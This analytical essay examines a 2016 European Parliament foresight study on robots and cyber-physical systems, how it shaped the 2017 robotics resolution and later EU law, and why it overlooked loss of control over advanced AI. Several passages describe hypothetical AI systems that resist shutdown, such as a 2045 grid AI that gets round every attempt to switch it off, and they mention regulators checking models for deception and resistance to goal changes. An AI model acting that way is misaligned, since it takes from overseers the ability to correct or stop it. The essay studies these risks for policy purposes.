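JURI had asked for help with civil law, and Delvaux's draft favoured a gradual and cautious approach that would "start with civil liability issues". This was sensible because if a lifting robot breaks someone's wrist, that person needs to know whom to sue, and a chapter on superintelligence wouldn't help them find out.

This explains why the study concentrated on ordinary robots, but not fully why it didn't discuss long-term risk. STOA had widened the question well beyond liability, and the study covered military robots. One recital in Delvaux's own draft mentioned a possible threat to the survival of the species.

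The better defence is that control is already a problem when products learn, people disengage and companies adopt technology to keep up with competitors, even without superhuman machines. Each of these can also make the others worse. Suppose an electricity company lets its software learn how to balance the grid. Costs fall, so its competitors do the same. After ten years, the engineers who balanced the grid by hand have retired, and nobody fully understands how the companies' programs respond to one another. A regulator then discovers that the software has been cutting off poorer districts first because people there complain less. It orders the companies to turn the software off, but they reply that they no longer know how to supply power without it.

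## What did Parliament and later EU law do with the study?

Parliament cited the study in its February 2017 resolution on robotics and credited the foresight unit with helping to write a charter for people who design robots. The resolution also includes some of the study's wording on farming and healthcare, which came mostly through another committee. It omits the study's main concept, soft impacts, and a warning about human survival that Delvaux had put in her draft. The EU has since passed laws on defective software, machines that learn and the most capable AI models. They address some of the same concerns, but there is no evidence that the study led to them.

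### The list of laws

The legal part of the study covered seven areas. For each one, the table gives an example question and an EU law of the time that legislators might have had to reconsider.

| Area | Illustrative question | EU law in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Does anyone in a driverless car need a licence? | The 2006 directive on driving licences |
| Trade | May a company export a drone that an army could arm? | The 2009 regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses |
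| Civil liberties | Who may see what a robot films in a bedroom? | The General Data Protection Regulation |
| Safety | How should a manufacturer protect people who work beside a robot arm? | The 2006 directive on machinery |
| Health | What tests must a robot pass before it gives out medicine? | The 1993 directive on medical devices |
| Energy and environment | Who collects a robot's circuits when it wears out? | The 2012 directive on electrical waste |
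| Issues for several committees | Who pays if a robot injures someone? | The 1985 directive on defective products |

Most of these questions had an obvious home in Parliament, such as the transport committee for driving licences and the trade committee for exports.

The driving licence directive sets minimum eyesight standards that make sense for drivers but may need review for driverless cars. If the standards applied to the only person in a driverless car, they would exclude blind people, who may have the most to gain from one.

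The study also called for a code of conduct for designers and users of cyber-physical systems. A code can cover things that are hard to write into law, such as how often a care robot should repeat a reminder, but nobody has to follow it.

### From draft to resolution

Delvaux finished her draft on 31 May 2016. Members of JURI proposed changes in October, and six other committees sent opinions that autumn. JURI approved its report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The whole Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report*.

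A resolution of this kind opens with recitals, which give reasons, and continues with numbered paragraphs, which make requests. It isn't binding, but the Commission is expected to respond to the requests, so a concern is more likely to lead to action if it appears in a numbered paragraph than in a recital.

| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | JURI's report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
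|---|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human intellect | Possible within decades, with a threat to control and survival | Possible in the long term | Same as JURI's report |
| Soft impacts | Named in a recital on human dignity | Term removed from the recital | Not mentioned |
| Human control | No general demand | Required "at all times" | Same as JURI's report |
| Research on risks | Short-term checks of "real risks" | Possible long-term risks | Same as JURI's report |
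| Electronic personality | A status with "specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with no mention of rights | Same as JURI's report |
| Lost jobs | Consider a basic income | Discuss a basic income and examine a robot tax | Neither |
| Credit to STOA | None | None in the opening citations or recitals | Study cited, help with the charter credited |

The main dispute before the final vote was about jobs. The day before the vote, Reda (2017), a JURI member from the Greens/EFA group, wrote that the report called for a general discussion of new employment models, taxes and social systems. Conservatives wanted to delete this entire clause because it mentioned a basic income, and they succeeded. Delvaux complained on Twitter about a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

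Parliament also became more cautious about liability. Delvaux had wanted strict liability as the rule. Under strict liability, if a robot mower ran over a neighbour's foot, the neighbour would have to prove the injury and its cause, but not that anyone had been careless. The resolution left the Commission to choose between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which puts responsibility on whoever could have reduced the risk. In the mower's case, that might be a manufacturer who could have fitted a better sensor.

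Parliament also clearly improved the proposal on responsibility. Delvaux had suggested that the more a robot could learn or act alone, the less responsible other parties should be. A company could then have reduced its responsibility by building a less predictable robot. In the final version, the more autonomous a robot is, the more responsible whoever trained it should be. Parliament added that "at least at the present stage" a human must be responsible.

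### The warning about survival

In her draft, Delvaux warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that if people were not prepared, humanity might struggle to control what it had made, and perhaps even to decide its own future and survive. By January JURI had cut this second warning and changed "within the space of a few decades" to "in the long-term". Parliament kept JURI's version.

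At least two members had tried to change the recital in October. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister and then the EU's foreign policy chief, proposed deleting it. Her amendment appears in *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)* on Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's work. Another amendment recorded by Parltrack would have kept a vaguer warning that AI might threaten human control "at some future point" if people did not monitor it closely. Neither amendment included a reason. JURI's final wording matches neither and looks like a compromise.

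Other changes suggest that members wanted less speculation of every kind. In the first batch of amendments, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), Delvaux proposed removing her prediction of "virtually unbounded prosperity". Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian member, suggested a recital about machines "with the capacity to think". JURI accepted it but changed "think" to "be trained". JURI also removed a remark about robots becoming self-aware. Kallas and two other liberals wanted to drop the opening reference to Frankenstein's monster, but it stayed.

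Some members wanted a stronger warning. Notis Marias, a Greek member, proposed a recital mentioning Stephen Hawking's objections to AI, but JURI left it out. Judging by the pattern of changes, the committee seems to have settled on a text that was less hopeful and less frightening than the draft. This would explain the cut, for which nobody gave a reason.

JURI had commissioned a separate study from Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the University of Artois, who had not advised the cut. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) agreed with Delvaux that humanity had to keep control of its creations and thought the point "worth reiterating". She suggested that a future EU robotics agency should identify and regulate dangerous areas of research, such as tiny robots that copy themselves. But she also worried that the term "smart robot" would feed Western fears of artificial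 creatures and hold back the industry, so members could have cited her study for or against the cut.

### What replaced the warning

The final text contains two requests that were not in Delvaux's draft. One is for research into the "possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI. This could have been more useful than the recital, because a research programme can produce new findings. But without the recital, nothing in the text explained which long-term risks Parliament had in mind, so the Commission could have met the request by funding a study of unemployment.

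Parliament also considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". This idea most likely came from two committee opinions printed with JURI's report, although neither uses the exact phrase. The civil liberties committee wanted robots to obey people and remain under their control, and the employment committee wanted designers to ensure human control and make a robot's operations reversible.

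The resolution leaves open what control "at all times" requires. If it means approving each action, the rule would ban a car's automatic emergency brake, which works because it acts before the driver can. If it only means being able to switch the system off, the driver has control, but so does a power company that can turn off its software, even if it no longer knows how to run the grid without it.

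Parliament then asked for a law on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", or until roughly 2027 to 2032. The study had looked ahead to 2050. A shorter horizon is reasonable for legislation, because a law about machines nobody can describe is likely to be vague or wrong.

Delvaux had dealt with this problem in her draft by asking the Commission to propose an update once robots became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. Nevejans liked the idea and gave the example of a miniature, long-lasting energy source, which could suddenly make new kinds of very small robot possible. But the resolution doesn't include the request. That may have been a greater loss than the survival recital, because the request would have given legislators a reason to return to the subject when their forecasts failed.

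### How the study's language got in

Two passages in Delvaux's draft closely resemble the study. One is the recital on "soft impacts". The other, which matches the study almost word for word, is a remark that robotics' potential for "empowerment" comes with a set of tensions or risks.

Delvaux may not have copied the study, because the two texts date from about the same time. The foresight unit had been using "soft impacts" since 2015, so that term probably came from the unit or its advisers. The empowerment passage could have been copied from either text into the other, or the same person could have worked on both.

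Two texts can also match because they drew on the same source. Delvaux's draft repeats Van Woensel and Kelly's forecast that 90% of jobs would need digital skills by 2020, but she attributes it to the European Commission.

The direction of influence is clearer after the study came out. Delvaux didn't use the term "cyber-physical" in her draft, but it appears in five numbered paragraphs of the resolution she eventually brought to a vote. Much of that language came through the committee on the environment and public health, which approved its opinion in October 2016 by 61 votes to none. That committee was a surprising source, because the foresight unit's staff had not listed it among the eight likely to find their briefing useful.

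The environment committee defined cyber-physical systems in almost the same words as the foresight unit. It also repeated the hopes expressed in the study for smaller farm machinery that would use less fertiliser, energy and water, and for doctors who could concentrate on prevention rather than treatment. Both passages reached the resolution with few changes, as did the committee's warning that someone could hack an implant, switch it off or wipe its memory.

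The internal market committee cited the study's technical annex in a footnote, but only for a business forecast that the digital transformation of European manufacturing could add €1.25 trillion in value in 2025. The resolution did not include the figure.

Parliament did not adopt two committee proposals that were among the closest to the study's scenarios. The environment committee wanted to stop insurers from using electronic health data to discriminate in their prices. The employment committee noted that enhancement could change the meaning of "disability" and said that nobody should suffer at work for refusing an implant, which is the protection that Ana, the imaginary warehouse worker, would need. Parliament's resolution does say that cyber-physical systems may change "our concepts about the healthy human body", but that statement would not protect a worker who refuses an implant.

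JURI dropped the term "soft impacts" while working on the amendments. Delvaux had written that soft impacts on human dignity would be hard to estimate but still needed attention if robots replaced human care. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted to replace this with a guarantee that human dignity was inviolable. Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, wanted to keep the term and add that designers should preserve people's dignity, autonomy and self-determination. JURI adopted most of Andersson's addition but not the term.

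The new version gives designers something to do, which helps if the problem is a robot that nags. It is less suited to effects that no designer causes alone. For example, people could gradually come to think that a daughter needn't phone because the robot sends her a report, even if every robot treats its owner with respect.

The formal credit to STOA came only with Parliament's resolution, which lists the study among its opening citations. JURI's report, published three weeks before the resolution was adopted, doesn't. The citation shows that someone thought the study deserved a mention, but not that members had read it, since documents of this kind often cite background material.

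### The robotics charter

Parliament attached a Charter on Robotics to the resolution and said that the foresight unit had helped to draw it up. Delvaux's draft, finished in May, already contained nearly the same charter but did not credit the unit. If the credit is accurate, the unit's staff must have helped before then. The charter would then be the strongest evidence of the unit's influence, though that influence would have come from its staff rather than from the published study.

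The charter has a code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and "licences" for designers and users. The word "licence" is misleading, because these are lists of good practice that no authority would issue or take away. Under them, designers should make a robot's decisions traceable and make sure people can tell that it is a robot, and users should not turn one into a weapon.

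The charter's approach to control is more practical than the demand for control "at all times". It calls reversibility a necessary condition of controllability and suggests that a robot should have a model of which actions it can undo. A warehouse robot can retrieve a box it put on the wrong shelf, but a farm robot can't collect pesticide it has already sprayed. A designer might therefore make the farm robot ask before spraying, although the charter doesn't propose this.

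Designers should also include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as long as these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The qualification makes sense for a driverless car, which shouldn't stop suddenly in the fast lane when a passenger presses a button. But it also lets a company argue that an off switch would spoil its product.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, thought the code was the most important recommendation. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), he explained that engineers and computer scientists rarely take classes in ethics. He liked the idea that applicants for research money should submit a risk assessment, and pointed out that a British standard for assessing the ethical risks of robots already existed. He also supported an EU robotics agency, arguing that people trust airliners partly because regulators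 certify them and investigators study every crash.

The EU never made the charter binding or created the robotics agency. In 2024 the Commission set up an AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models.

### Electronic personality

Winfield regretted that most news reports had concentrated on "personhood" for robots. This was only one of the options that Parliament asked the Commission to explore.

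Suppose a delivery robot that has learned its own routes knocks over a pedestrian and breaks a shop window. The robot's owner blames the software company, which blames whatever the robot learned on the street. If the robot were an electronic person, the victims could make their claims against the robot itself.

A robot has no money unless someone provides it, so compensation would depend on other options in the list, such as compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Delvaux's draft allowed for a fund that could receive payments for a robot's services. Under another option, the owner and manufacturer would be liable for damage to property only up to the amount in the fund. If the window cost €8,000 and the fund held €5,000, the shopkeeper would lose €3,000. The limit would not apply to the pedestrian's injuries.

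Nevejans thought electronic personality was unhelpful and inappropriate. Her main argument starts from the fact that a company, though a legal person, can act only because human beings act for it. If a human also stands behind the robot, the new status is an elaborate way of reaching that human. If no human does, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness or a will of its own as someone who can take part in legal life. She didn't expect that to be possible within 10 to 15 years.

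She also argued that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would pay victims more effectively. This argument is hard to rebut. In the delivery robot example, an insurer can pay the pedestrian's hospital bill whether or not the robot is a legal person.

Her argument about rights is less convincing, because legislators can choose which rights to attach to a legal status. She asked whether a farm robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary, but companies can own property and sue people without having a right to leave. Delvaux did invite the question by mentioning "specific rights" in her draft, but JURI removed those words.

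Nevejans's last objection to the status was that she feared calling a tool a person would blur the line between people and machines and eventually lower the standing of people. This is difficult to test, but it seems more likely to happen when the law treats a robot with a face as a person than when it treats a company as one.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts, including Nevejans, criticised the idea in an open letter to the Commission. Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences, as Agence Europe's *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reported. She was right about what the resolution says, but she did not address Nevejans's point that the status would be unnecessary.

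The best argument for giving robots legal personhood is probably that a victim would have one place to send a claim when several companies blame one another. However, a compulsory insurer could serve the same purpose. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) also warned in *Of, for, and by the people* that people could use such robots to shield themselves from liability. For example, a manufacturer might transfer its legal duties to a robot that couldn't pay.

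The charter was already at odds with giving machines legal personality, since it treats "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission concluded that machines didn't need legal personality for liability purposes. Parliament took the same view in October 2020, in a resolution that Voss had drafted. The EU has not introduced legal personality for machines.

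### Liability for software

The Commission sent Parliament a formal response in 2017, which Parltrack lists, but it did not propose the robotics directive that Parliament had requested. In September 2022 it proposed two liability laws that covered much more than robots, but only one was adopted.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs in a robot or on a remote server, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. As before, victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but they don't have to prove negligence.

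This closes the gap in the earlier example of a robot sold in 2030 whose arm becomes dangerous after an update in 2033. If its own update caused the defect, the manufacturer can no longer escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold. The manufacturer may also be liable for failing to supply an update the robot needs to stay safe.

The directive also covers products that keep learning. Courts must consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety, and a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains responsible for the harm it causes. A court can presume a product is defective if this seems likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would find the defect excessively difficult to prove. These rules address a problem close to the one Delvaux described in 2016, and they are simpler than giving robots legal personhood.

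The directive would help the imaginary heart patient only in some cases. He has a stronger claim than before if his robot injures him, or if its pressure on him to take a tablet causes a psychological illness that a doctor can confirm. If he gives in and takes a tablet he doesn't want, he has suffered no damage that the directive covers.

The Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. Suppose a hiring program rejects an applicant because of her ethnic background. She hasn't been physically injured, so the product rules don't help her. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about the program and, in some circumstances, presumed that the company's fault had caused the decision.

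In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected. Supporters of the withdrawal thought companies already had enough new rules to follow. The applicant can still sue for discrimination, but she has to rely on national procedures and other EU laws to find out how the program worked.

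### Machines that keep learning

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It will require manufacturers to make sure that machines whose behaviour changes as they learn don't go beyond their defined task and area of movement. For example, a weeding robot will have to stay within its assigned field even as it gets better at recognising thistles.

The machine must also record data about its safety decisions, and people must be able to correct it "at all times" to keep it safe. Parliament used the same phrase in its demand for human control, but the phrase is common in EU law and doesn't prove a connection. It is also more precise here, because it refers to being able to correct a particular machine.

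An independent body must assess some parts before sale. If a forklift uses machine learning to recognise people and brake for them, for example, the manufacturer can't just declare that this safety function works. The assessment should catch some dangerous systems, but it may miss behaviour that the forklift learns later, so the limits on its task and movement matter too.

The regulation is mainly about physical safety, though it also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause, which is unusual for a safety law. But a care robot could be physically safe and still learn to ask its questions when a patient is too tired to argue.

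### Loss of control in the AI Act

The AI Act (2024/1689) deals most directly with loss of control. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which don't need a body or any connection to a machine. The Act therefore covers text-only software, which the definition of a cyber-physical system did not clearly include.

The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A computer doing a billion billion calculations a second would need about 116 days for that. The threshold is only a rough guide, since a smaller model can be dangerous and a larger one may not be. The Commission can therefore also designate models for other reasons.

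Developers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's recitals mention problems of control and models that copy themselves. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

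The code goes much further than Parliament did in 2017. Developers who sign it commit to checking their models for tendencies such as deception and resistance to having their goals changed. They must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do if a model exceeds that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show this in another way.

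These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The Act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products.

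Under the new rules, developers do much of the risk assessment themselves and set their own limits on acceptable risk. This is a weakness, because a regulator has to judge methods that the developer may understand much better. Still, a legal duty to look for loss of control goes much further than a recital saying that AI might one day surpass human intellect.

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the governments added them during negotiations, as models such as the one behind ChatGPT, released in November 2022, became widely used. The arrival of these models explains the rules much better than the 2016 study does, though there was some continuity among the people involved. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, had been on the employment committee when it voted for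 human control of robots in 2016.

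## What could the method bring to light, and what could it not?

The foresight unit's method was good at finding changes in everyday life that nobody could measure in advance, but none of its six steps required anyone to look for a rare catastrophe. The study does not discuss advanced AI, and this seems to be mostly because of the subject and experts STOA chose. STOA could have chosen differently and kept the same steps.

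### What the method did well

A workshop on what people may come to feel for a machine has a much better chance than an ordinary risk assessment of anticipating how users will react when the machine is replaced. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT, with a newer one. Some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. An ordinary risk assessment would have had little to record, because the change broke no safety rule and the new model did better on most tests. In 2016, STOA's participants were already discussing robots that appear to have feelings.

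The method also suited questions that no single committee was responsible for. In *Making autonomy in robotics and law*, a set of recommendations from the EU-funded project EPINET, Rommetveit, Strand and colleagues expected robots to cross from one regulated sector to another as they moved about more freely. A delivery robot that left a warehouse, travelled along a pavement and entered a block of flats, for example, would pass from workplace safety to traffic law to privacy at home. The unit started from the machine and its effects, so it could study the robot in all three settings.

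The researchers also kept a list of concerns that they thought law couldn't address, instead of dropping them. The list shows that someone had thought of the control of "super smart" cyborgs, for example. But nobody was responsible for returning to the list later.

### A subject defined by physical machines

The study was unlikely to cover software with no physical body, because the European Parliamentary Research Service treated physical impact as the distinguishing feature of cyber-physical systems.

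Two weeks after Parliament's staff announced the study, Sandberg (2016), in *Law-abiding robots?*, made a similar complaint about Delvaux's draft resolution. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that the draft was mostly about robots, although their software makes them autonomous and hard to deal with. That software may run in the cloud or in a distant country. He thought legislators would need either stricter liability for software or a way to tie it more closely to the robot.

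Sandberg also mentioned organisations that run on rules written into computer programs. One of these, The DAO, had just gone badly wrong. Investors had put about $150 million into this fund, which existed as a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. On 17 June 2016 someone began exploiting a flaw in the code and drained about a third of the money. The fund had no manager who could freeze the account, so in July Ethereum's users changed the network's records to return the money. The program wasn't intelligent and moved nothing physical, but its owners couldn't correct it for several weeks.

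Sandberg was writing about the draft and didn't mention STOA's study. His point applies less to the study in one respect, because the researchers included networks as well as robots. Software that balances a smart grid was within their subject, even though it may be spread over hundreds of computers. But his point applies more strongly in another respect, because the researchers' definition gave them a reason to leave The DAO out, whereas Delvaux could add a paragraph on any kind of AI she liked.

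Still, the definition didn't prevent the researchers from asking what would happen if operators no longer understood an AI that ran a port or a power grid, because such an AI would count as cyber-physical however intelligent it became. The method didn't impose the definition either, since choosing the topic was the first step and STOA could have chosen AI.

### Seven fields and no place for general ability

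An expert on farming reports developments in farming, so progress that belongs to no particular field may go unreported, even if it will eventually matter to every field.

Mnih and colleagues had already reported some progress of this kind in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Their DeepMind program learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The researchers used the same design and settings for every game, and in 29 of them the program reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score. They trained a fresh copy for each game, so this was still far from a program that can do many things at once. But the results suggested that one method might work on very different tasks, and none of the seven experts had an obvious reason to mention them.

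Splitting the subject by field also hides a type of risk. Sandberg noted that insurers were worried about "huge correlated risks" from autonomous cars. If 10,000 drivers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious crash in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten crashes and will nearly always see fewer than twenty. Now suppose 10,000 cars run the same software, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fault that crashes them all. The average is still ten crashes a year, but on average 999 years in every thousand will have none and one will have 10,000. If the same software also runs tractors and hospital equipment, an expert who studies only cars will underestimate the damage a fault could do.

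STOA had opportunities to consider the fields together. The experts met social scientists at the envisioning workshop, where anyone could have asked what the fields had in common. The unit could also have ordered a paper on AI in general, a small addition to the project's existing seven.

### Experts who knew the applications

Choosing experts by application affects what they consider realistic. Rommetveit and colleagues found that lawyers had to rely on roboticists as their main source of knowledge about future research, and that roboticists complained that the public and policymakers expected too much of robots. A roboticist who has spent years trying to get machines to pick up objects is likely to give sober advice about care robots, but may have no particular insight into software that learns from text.

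The EPINET researchers also warned of "machine-centrism", which in practice meant treating society's concerns as obstacles to developing robots. STOA avoided the worst of this by giving philosophers and social scientists much of the work. These scholars could correct an engineer's view of what patients want, but probably not of where AI research was heading.

AI researchers would have given STOA a different picture. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 of them for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* in May and June 2016, as STOA's study was coming out. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

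AI researchers' forecasts were far from perfect. They expected AI to be able to write a good high-school history essay in about 2026, but it could do so several years earlier. Even with the wrong dates, they might have put the subject on STOA's agenda, and that would have been enough for a study exploring possible futures.

### Attention to soft impacts

Van Woensel and Vrščaj built their framework around effects on society, including soft impacts, and a catastrophe is an extreme hard impact. Someone could assume that the safety experts were dealing with catastrophes, but they were working on medical devices and robot arms.

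Loss of control over advanced AI falls between hard and soft impacts. Everyone would agree that human extinction is harmful, so it isn't soft in that sense. But in 2016 nobody could calculate its probability from past cases, as engineers can with factory accidents.

The method did leave room to consider serious failures. Van Woensel and Joseph wrote that the STEEPED checklist was meant to ensure that "all possible outcomes are explored". The European Parliamentary Research Service later described the process as a way to anticipate and avoid undesirable scenarios. Van Woensel and McCormack considered serious failures, but only in the field of security.

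Nothing in the checklist prevents anyone from using it on an unlikely and severe event. Suppose that in 2045 one AI system balances the electricity grids of twelve countries, starts to behave dangerously and gets round every attempt to switch it off. The seven headings lead straight to useful questions:

- **Social:** How would people get food and information during a long blackout?
- **Technological:** Can engineers isolate one country's grid from the rest?
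- **Environmental:** What would happen at chemical plants that lost power?
- **Economic:** Which companies would lose money from an early shutdown, and might they resist it?
- **Political:** Who has the authority to order a shutdown in twelve countries at once?
- **Ethical:** How much suffering from a blackout is acceptable to regain control?
- **Demographic:** How many elderly people depend on electrical equipment at home?

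An MEP could ask several of these questions even if the AI never arrives, because a cyberattack might create the same emergency.

### Scenarios without probabilities or failures

Readers could learn from STOA's scenarios how a milking robot might change a farmer's life. But the scenarios had no probabilities attached, and the main themes that came out of them assumed that the machines worked, so readers could not tell whether a committee should spend time on a disaster with a 1% chance of happening.

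Leaving out probabilities makes it easier to consider unlikely events. If the scenario writers had kept only the four most likely futures, superhuman AI would almost certainly have been replaced by something like smart fridges. Leaving out failures was more damaging, and the people involved chose to do it, since an exploratory scenario can include a machine that goes wrong as easily as one that works.

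JURI, the committee that commissioned the study, may have influenced that choice. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, advises that a foresight method should to some degree meet its sponsor's needs. JURI needed material for a resolution on civil law, and scenarios about ordinary life with robots suited that purpose better than a story about a grid that nobody could switch off.

### A last step that looks for existing laws

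The phrase about cyborgs probably led to nothing further because the search was for existing laws to review. But the unit hadn't limited itself to existing law, since the European Parliamentary Research Service's policy briefing left room for new legislation and other kinds of rule. A one-line entry could have stated a legal finding: "No current law requires the developer of a very capable AI system to show that people can shut it down."

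The lawyers in the last step seem to have filtered out very little about highly capable AI, because the earlier steps passed them almost nothing on the subject. Parliament's staff based their security post on the technical briefing paper, an early product of the project, and the post doesn't mention highly capable AI.

| Possible cause | Did the method require it? | What STOA could have done |
|---|---|---|
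| Physical machines only | No | Choose AI, with or without a body, as the topic |
| A scan divided into seven fields | No | Order an eighth paper on general-purpose AI |
| Experts chosen by application | No | Invite AI researchers to the workshops |
| Attention to soft impacts | Partly, because the framework emphasised them | Hold one session on severe events |
| No probabilities or failures in the scenarios | Only the lack of probabilities | Write a fifth scenario about a failure |
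| A search for existing laws | Partly, because lawyers started from laws they knew | List risks that no law covered |

The choice of experts probably mattered most. An AI researcher at the first workshop could have questioned the definition, the seven fields and the absence of failures, whereas a fifth scenario by the same group might only have described a variation on technology it had already covered, such as tractors.

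### Is it worth thinking about remote possibilities?

One can reasonably argue that STOA was right not to address advanced AI. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who spent their time on speculative technologies. He was writing mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but his argument applies to AI too.

Nordmann criticized a type of sentence that begins with "if" and ends with an urgent "then". For example, if people could one day live forever, then anyone who opposes the research today is letting people die. Such a sentence turns something merely possible into something to act on now. One of his own examples is that if machines gain more agency, then criminal law must change to hold them responsible. Delvaux's proposal for electronic personality had much the same structure, though it was about civil law.

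Nordmann objected to such reasoning on three grounds:

1. It gets people to believe in a future without giving them evidence for it.
2. Ethical concern is scarce, so attention to an incredible future comes at the expense of present problems.
3. People can't coherently judge a future in which they have become a different kind of being, because their standards belong to the life they have now.

The last objection is strong against some claims about enhancement but weak against worries about loss of control, since people can understand being unable to switch something off without imagining being superhuman.

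Nordmann contrasted all this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without having to assume any scientific breakthrough. He also discussed an essay by Nick Bostrom, who argued that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption". Nordmann replied that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. As of 2026, Bostrom's warning looks like the better guide, but this doesn't prove that his argument was good in 2006.

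The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), arguing that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought people should concentrate on whatever would do most to protect or create what is valuable, rather than argue about how likely a scenario is. She pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

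An unlikely event can merit Parliament's attention if it would kill enough people. The EU had about 510 million people in 2016, so an event with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all of them would have an expected death toll of about 51,000. That is about twice the number of people who died on the EU's roads that year, and road safety is widely accepted as worth Parliament's time.

The argument's weakness is that its probability of 1 in 10,000 is invented. If the probability were 1 in 10 million, the expected number of deaths would fall to 51, and an MEP could save more lives by improving a few road junctions. Roache is right that a low probability doesn't settle the matter, but legislators still need a rough idea of how low it is to compare risks.

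Nordmann suggested recognising reasonable extrapolations by checking whether they underpin research that is currently being funded. By 2016 human-level AI arguably met this test, so his argument gave an MEP less reason to ignore advanced AI than it might seem. In 2014 Google had bought DeepMind, whose founders openly wanted to build general AI. OpenAI started in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, and its founders wrote in their announcement that human-level AI could do enormous good or enormous damage. An MEP could have asked what these companies were trying to build and what they would do if they succeeded, without believing that they would succeed.

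Nordmann did not object to fiction that people use to reflect on themselves, because readers don't have to believe it. STOA's scenarios were fiction of this kind, at least until the lawyers used them to decide which laws might need review. Michelfelder (2011) went further in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, arguing that speculation about computing can bring up values and questions that people would otherwise miss. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* (2020) discusses how to tell useful thought experiments from irrelevant speculation.

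For a legislator, a good test of a speculation is whether it suggests a small step worth taking now. Banning research on superhuman AI in 2016 would have done a lot of harm if the sceptics were right. Requesting a short report every two years on what AI could do would have taken almost no effort, and the reports would have been useful even if progress had stopped.

### How other tools might have done

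Parliament could also have used other kinds of scenario. *The Future of Transportation* (Ryan, 2019) compares six kinds, drawing on SHERPA, an EU-funded project. The last column of the table applies each to the question STOA missed.

| Type of scenario | Ryan's assessment | Possible use for advanced AI in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Best case, status quo and worst case | Three conflicting futures may confuse policymakers | Someone would have had to write a worst case |
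| Four futures from two uncertainties | May be too simple | Fast or slow progress, with strong or weak human control |
| Dark scenario | Shows what to avoid, but not how to reach a better future | How people might lose control, step by step |
| Ethical dilemma | Often has no clear answer | Whether to shut down a dangerous system that hospitals need |
| Narrative | Engaging, but often misses many of the issues | Life with a machine that gradually takes over decisions |
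| Policy scenario | Plausible, and clear about what to do | Limited, because it would have stopped in about 2022 |

Ryan preferred the policy scenario, which looks only five or six years ahead and avoids science fiction. This is a reasonable judgement about what policymakers find useful, but it isn't based on a test of which type of scenario best anticipates the future.

Keeping a scenario short-term and plausible evidently doesn't make it accurate. Ryan's own scenario was set in 2025, so it can now be partly tested. It began with a workshop of 20 experts, and more than 30 experts and then over 100 members of the public had the chance to improve it. Its main character, Hans, commutes to his office in Munich in his own self-driving Waymo. In 2025 Waymo was running taxis in a handful of American cities, and nobody in Munich could buy one of its cars. Ryan also expected self-driving vehicles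 to have more accidents per mile than human drivers, but Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious crashes.

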